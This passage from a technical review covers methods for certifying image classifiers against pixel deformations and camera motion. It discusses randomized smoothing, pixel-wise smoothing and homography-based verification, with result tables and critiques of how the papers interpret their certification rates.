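| 0.5 | 0.001 | 35 | 89 | 33 | 48 |

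A certificate here means only that the predicted label cannot change, even if that label is wrong. The CIFAR10 percentages can therefore exceed the network's clean accuracy, and they are higher than its certified accuracy.

On MNIST, the choice of verifier matters more than the smoothness limit. For a displacement of 0.5 pixels and no smoothness limit, the exact verifier certifies 76 images and DeepPoly certifies none. The exact verifier takes 97 seconds per image, compared with 0.8 for DeepPoly. Certificates become rare before the displacement reaches a full pixel. On another MNIST network, the share of images certified by the exact verifier fell from 50 percent at 0.5 pixels to 15 percent at 0.7 and 5 percent at 0.9.

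Under the strictest smoothness limit, $\gamma=0.001$, deformations are little more than plain shifts, since displacements at the left and right edges of an MNIST image differ by at most 0.027 pixels. Methods that describe the motion with a few parameters work much better in such simple cases. DeepG, which also uses DeepPoly, certified 77 percent of images against shifts of up to 2 pixels in both directions, though on a different MNIST network.

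Ruoss and colleagues themselves recommend specialised methods for rotations, because a rotation moves pixels far from the centre a long way. At 10 degrees, the corner pixels of an MNIST image move by more than 3 pixels. The displacement changes evenly across the image, and at 10 degrees the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ by at most 0.17 pixels. There is therefore no singularity at the centre of rotation, although Ruoss and colleagues give one as a second reason.

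Smoothing certifies larger radii for displacement fields, but each radius limits the combined displacement of all pixels. *DeformRS* reports a certified accuracy of 90 percent on MNIST and 60 percent on CIFAR10 at a radius of 2 pixels. A single pixel could move by 2 pixels, but if all 784 pixels of an MNIST image move by the same distance, the certificate covers only 2/√784, or about 0.07 pixels each.

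### What a moving camera does to a picture

Moving the camera also displaces pixels by different amounts, which depend on the scene. In the standard pinhole model, a point at horizontal position $X$, height $Y$ and depth $Z$ appears at $(fX/Z,\,fY/Z)$, measured from the centre of the picture, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. If the camera moves sideways by $t$, the point moves by $ft/Z$ in the picture. With a focal length of 386 pixels, moving the camera 5 cm sideways shifts an object 2.8 metres away by 6.9 pixels and a wall twice as far away by 3.4 pixels.

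When a camera moves sideways, a near object shifts across the picture more than the wall behind it, and no shift of the original picture can reproduce this. The object also uncovers a strip of wall on one side and hides a strip on the other, so the new picture contains details that the old one lacks. Moving the camera forward enlarges near things more than distant ones. Turning it on the spot moves points by amounts that do not depend on depth, but stretches the picture unevenly. Only rolling the camera about its line of sight produces an ordinary rotation of the picture.

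To compute the new picture in general, a program needs the depth of every point, including points hidden at first. A *point cloud*, a dense list of coloured points in three dimensions, supplies this information. The program projects all the points onto the picture for a given camera position and keeps the nearest one at each pixel.

### Voting over random camera positions

In *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) add Gaussian noise to the camera's position or orientation. They compute an image from the point cloud for each random position or orientation, classify each image with the base network, and take the most common label. Two movements along the same axis add up, and because each image comes directly from the point cloud, combining them adds no resampling error. The usual smoothing formula then gives a radius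 in metres or degrees.

They built a simulated room, MetaRoom, with 20 household objects, and tested 120 views from a distance of 2.8 metres. The noise level equalled the attack range, so a certificate required the right label to have at least 84 percent of the vote. They used 1,000 pictures per vote and a confidence of 99 percent. For a ResNet-50 trained on pictures with the same kind of camera motion, the accuracies in percent were:

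| Camera motion (each ±) | Smoothed, clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards or backwards, 10 cm | 86.7 | 81.7 |
| Sideways, 5 cm | 86.7 | 70.8 |
| Up or down, 5 cm | 94.2 | 89.2 |
| Roll, 7° | 95.0 | 88.3 |
| Pitch (tilting up or down), 2.5° | 94.2 | 86.7 |
| Yaw (turning left or right), 2.5° | 99.2 | 96.7 |

These movements are visible: a yaw of 2.5 degrees shifts the 160-pixel-wide picture by about 17 pixels. The room is an easy test, though, because the training images show the same objects against the same walls.

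The theorem's stated scope also includes combinations of translation with rotation about a fixed axis, but the parameters of these combinations generally do not add up as the theorem assumes. For example, a camera that twice moves 1 metre forward and then turns 90 degrees ends up 1.4 metres from its starting point, not 2. This does not affect the experiments, because each one moves the camera along or around a single axis.

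A larger difficulty is that, even after certification, every prediction needs pictures from many positions around the current one. The robot must either move its camera repeatedly or have the point cloud and know its exact position. If it had the point cloud and knew its position, it could compute the view from the intended position and would hardly need the vote. Hu and colleagues tried the vote on a real robot arm with ten camera positions per prediction. For movements of up to 1.25 cm or 2.5 degrees, it raised accuracy under the worst of ten displacements by 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points. They did not certify the arm's predictions.

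### Moving the noise to the pixels

A year later, the same team removed the need to shake the camera. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) follows the approach of TSS, but uses evenly spaced camera positions instead of angles. The method adds noise to the pixels of the single image the classifier receives, and only the certification program moves the camera.

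TSS used a Lipschitz constant to cover the gaps between its sampled angles, but these pictures allow a simpler argument. Each pixel takes the colour of a single point in the cloud, so its pixel curve is a staircase. If the spacing of the positions is no wider than the shortest step of any staircase, then at every position in between, each pixel has the colour it has at one of the two neighbouring positions. Let $D$ be the pixel distance between the two neighbouring pictures, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ the distances from the picture in between to each of them. Every pixel that differs between the two ends contributes to exactly one of $d_1$ and $d_2$, so

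$$d_1^2+d_2^2=D^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min(d_1,d_2)\le \frac{D}{\sqrt2}.$$

The program issues a certificate if the largest $D/\sqrt2$ is below the smallest radius from the votes.

In their experiments, however, Hu and colleagues chose the spacing between positions from a quantile of over 99 percent across the pixels, rather than using the shortest step. They then averaged the resulting number of positions over all images. Some pixels may therefore change twice between neighbouring positions, which the proof does not cover.

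The next table compares the two kinds of noise for movement along the line of sight. The denoiser is a pretrained image generator that removes noise before classification.

| Method | Certified accuracy, ±10 mm | Certified accuracy, ±20 mm | Pictures to compute (±10 mm) | Time per image (±10 mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the camera position | 49.1% | 47.5% | 10,000 | 2,086 s |
| Noise on the pixels | 22.3% | 19.2% | 3,500 | 173 s |
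| Noise on the pixels, with denoiser | 39.2% | 30.0% | 3,500 | – |

The abstract's "approximately 80% certified accuracy" means 80 percent of the score in the first row, or 39.2 percent. The first-row score is low because it uses networks trained for pixel noise. With suitable networks, the same method reached 81.7 percent certified accuracy in 2022 for a range ten times as wide, compared with 14.2 percent for pixel noise. For yaw, pixel noise reached about 15 percent certified accuracy at 0.25 degrees and, with stronger noise, 5.8 percent at 2.5 degrees. The stronger noise also reduced clean accuracy to 31.6 percent.

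One variant needs only a single image with depth, such as one from a depth camera, instead of a point cloud of the entire room. It assumes that points missing from this image stay hidden behind visible ones as the camera moves. This assumption excludes cases like the earlier example, where the camera's movement uncovers a strip of wall.

### Deterministic proofs and flat scenes

*Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, a 2023 workshop paper by Hanjiang Hu, Changliu Liu and Ding Zhao, described the first deterministic method for camera motion, which also relies on a dense point cloud. A simplified version became a benchmark in the annual competition for network verifiers. The benchmark gives each pixel a lower and an upper limit over the camera's movement. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*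 (2025), typical ranges of movement are 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees. Smoothing certified ranges ten thousand times larger in the same room. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still describes the benchmark's ranges as tiny.

Durand and colleagues, who work at the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, avoid the point cloud by assuming that the scene is flat. The depth of every point then follows from its place in the picture. Two views of a plane are linked by a *homography*, a transformation that keeps straight lines straight but not necessarily parallel. Its matrix is

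$$H=K\left(R-\frac{1}{d}\,t\,n^{\top}\right)K^{-1}.$$

Here $R$ and $t$ are the rotation and translation between the two camera positions, $n$ is the direction perpendicular to the plane, and $d$ is the plane's distance from the first camera. The matrix $K$ contains the focal length and the picture's centre $(x_c,y_c)$. To find the source point of an output pixel $(u,v)$, the program multiplies $(u,v,1)$ by the inverse of $H$ and divides the first two entries of the result by the third.

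For a yaw of angle $\psi$, with $a=u-x_c$ and $b=v-y_c$, this gives

$$u_0=x_c+f\,\frac{f\sin\psi+a\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi-a\sin\psi},\qquad v_0=y_c+\frac{f\,b}{f\cos\psi-a\sin\psi}.$$

In an MNIST image with a focal length of 43 pixels, a yaw of 5 degrees moves the source point of a pixel at the centre by 3.8 pixels. It moves the source points of pixels halfway up the left and right edges by 4.0 and 4.2 pixels.

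The rest of the method follows PWL, which needs a Lipschitz constant to make its lines sound. No such constant exists where $f\cos\psi$ equals $a\sin\psi$, because the denominator in the division is zero and the source point goes to infinity. The output pixel's line of sight is then at a right angle to the camera's original direction. Durand and colleagues found that this happens only at yaw angles between 72 and 90 degrees, far outside their attack ranges of up to 20 degrees. Within those ranges, the slope is steepest at one of a few angles that they can calculate in advance.

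The paper also presents a faster version of PWL that processes pixels in parallel, halves the attack range at the start of the search and uses two lines on each side of the curve. For ordinary rotations of CIFAR10 images by 5 degrees, computing the bounds took 99 seconds per image instead of 910, which is the 89 percent saving the paper advertises. At 20 degrees the saving was 40 percent, and the area between the lines was 7 percent smaller. The paper also lists a correction that matters more for soundness. The Lipschitz constant in the PWL code had left out the slope of the fitted line, and a constant that is too small can produce bounds that exclude real images.

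### The assumptions behind the formula

The method requires a known focal length and an image without lens distortion. The plane must not pass through the camera, and nothing may block the view of the plane from any camera position. If the camera only rotates, the translation $t$ is zero and the formula no longer depends on the plane, so certificates for roll, pitch and yaw also hold for scenes with depth. Even then, padding replaces the scenery that a rotating camera would bring into view.

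The effect of a camera translation on the image depends only on the ratio of the translation to the distance from the scene. A step of 1 metre changes the view of a flat surface 2 metres away as much as a step of 10 metres changes the view of one 20 metres away. The published formulas for translations apply to a level camera above flat ground, where a sideways step shears the picture. This suits runways and road markings. For a traffic sign that faces the camera, a sideways step would only shift the picture, and a forward step would enlarge it.

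### Results, and what the uncertified cases mean

Durand and colleagues tested competition networks on 100 images per dataset. They used black padding and the verifier VENUS. The first six rows give the percentage of cases certified:

| Camera motion | MNIST | CIFAR10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forwards, 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
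| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |
| Cases that timed out, of 600 | 0 | 2 | 178 |
| Average time for the bounds | 42 s | 1,859 s | 293 s |
| Average time for the verifier | 8 s | 41 s | 5,324 s |

The table does not establish Durand and colleagues' conclusion that the networks are highly vulnerable to camera motion. As in the PWL experiments, a case without a certificate either timed out or ended with a mislabelled image that the transformation may be unable to produce. The paper does not report how many of these images come from a real camera position, so the number of true counterexamples is unknown. On MNIST nothing timed out, so every uncertified case ended with such an image. On GTSRB, 30 percent of the cases timed out. On a wider CIFAR10 network, half of the yaw cases timed out, and VENUS certified only 6 percent.

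The roll results suggest that loose bounds explain part of the failure. With fine splitting, Super-DeepG certified 98 of 100 MNIST images for ordinary rotations over a range twelve times as wide. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but Durand and colleagues also describe splitting as the usual way to handle wide ranges.

On the MNIST network, the certified percentage falls quickly as the yaw range grows:

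| Yaw range, from 0° to | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some of this fall may reflect a real loss of robustness. With the focal length of 43 pixels used above, which fits the reported critical angles, a 10-degree yaw moves the picture by 7.6 pixels, more than a quarter of its width. That can push part of a digit out of the frame, and no verifier could then prove that the label stays the same.

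The choice of padding affects the results when the range is small. On CIFAR10 with a yaw of up to 2.5 degrees, VENUS certified 34 percent of cases with black padding, 33 percent with grey and 35 percent when the image wrapped around. It certified 42 percent when the padding repeated the border pixels or mirrored the image, probably because neither method creates a sharp edge at the border. At 5 degrees, all five padding methods gave between 7 and 9 percent. Mirrored padding did not help on GTSRB, where the result stayed at zero.

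In the last test, Durand and colleagues trained a small residual network to tell whether a runway is visible in a 32 by 32 pixel picture, to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. The network classified 594 of 656 test pictures correctly, and they drew the verification cases from those 594. They certified 16 percent of these cases for translations of 10 cm and 1 percent for rotations of 1 degree. Training had included random rotations, shifts and changes of perspective, but no method that makes a network easier to certify.

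The figures again do not separate timeouts from counterexamples, so they do not show that a 1-degree turn fools the classifier on 99 percent of pictures. The translation result is especially hard to interpret. From a height of 50 metres, moving the camera by 10 cm would shift the ground in such a small picture by less than 0.05 pixels. If the computation used realistic heights, a failure rate of 84 percent would be surprising for a network with 90 percent accuracy, and loose bounds would be a likely cause.
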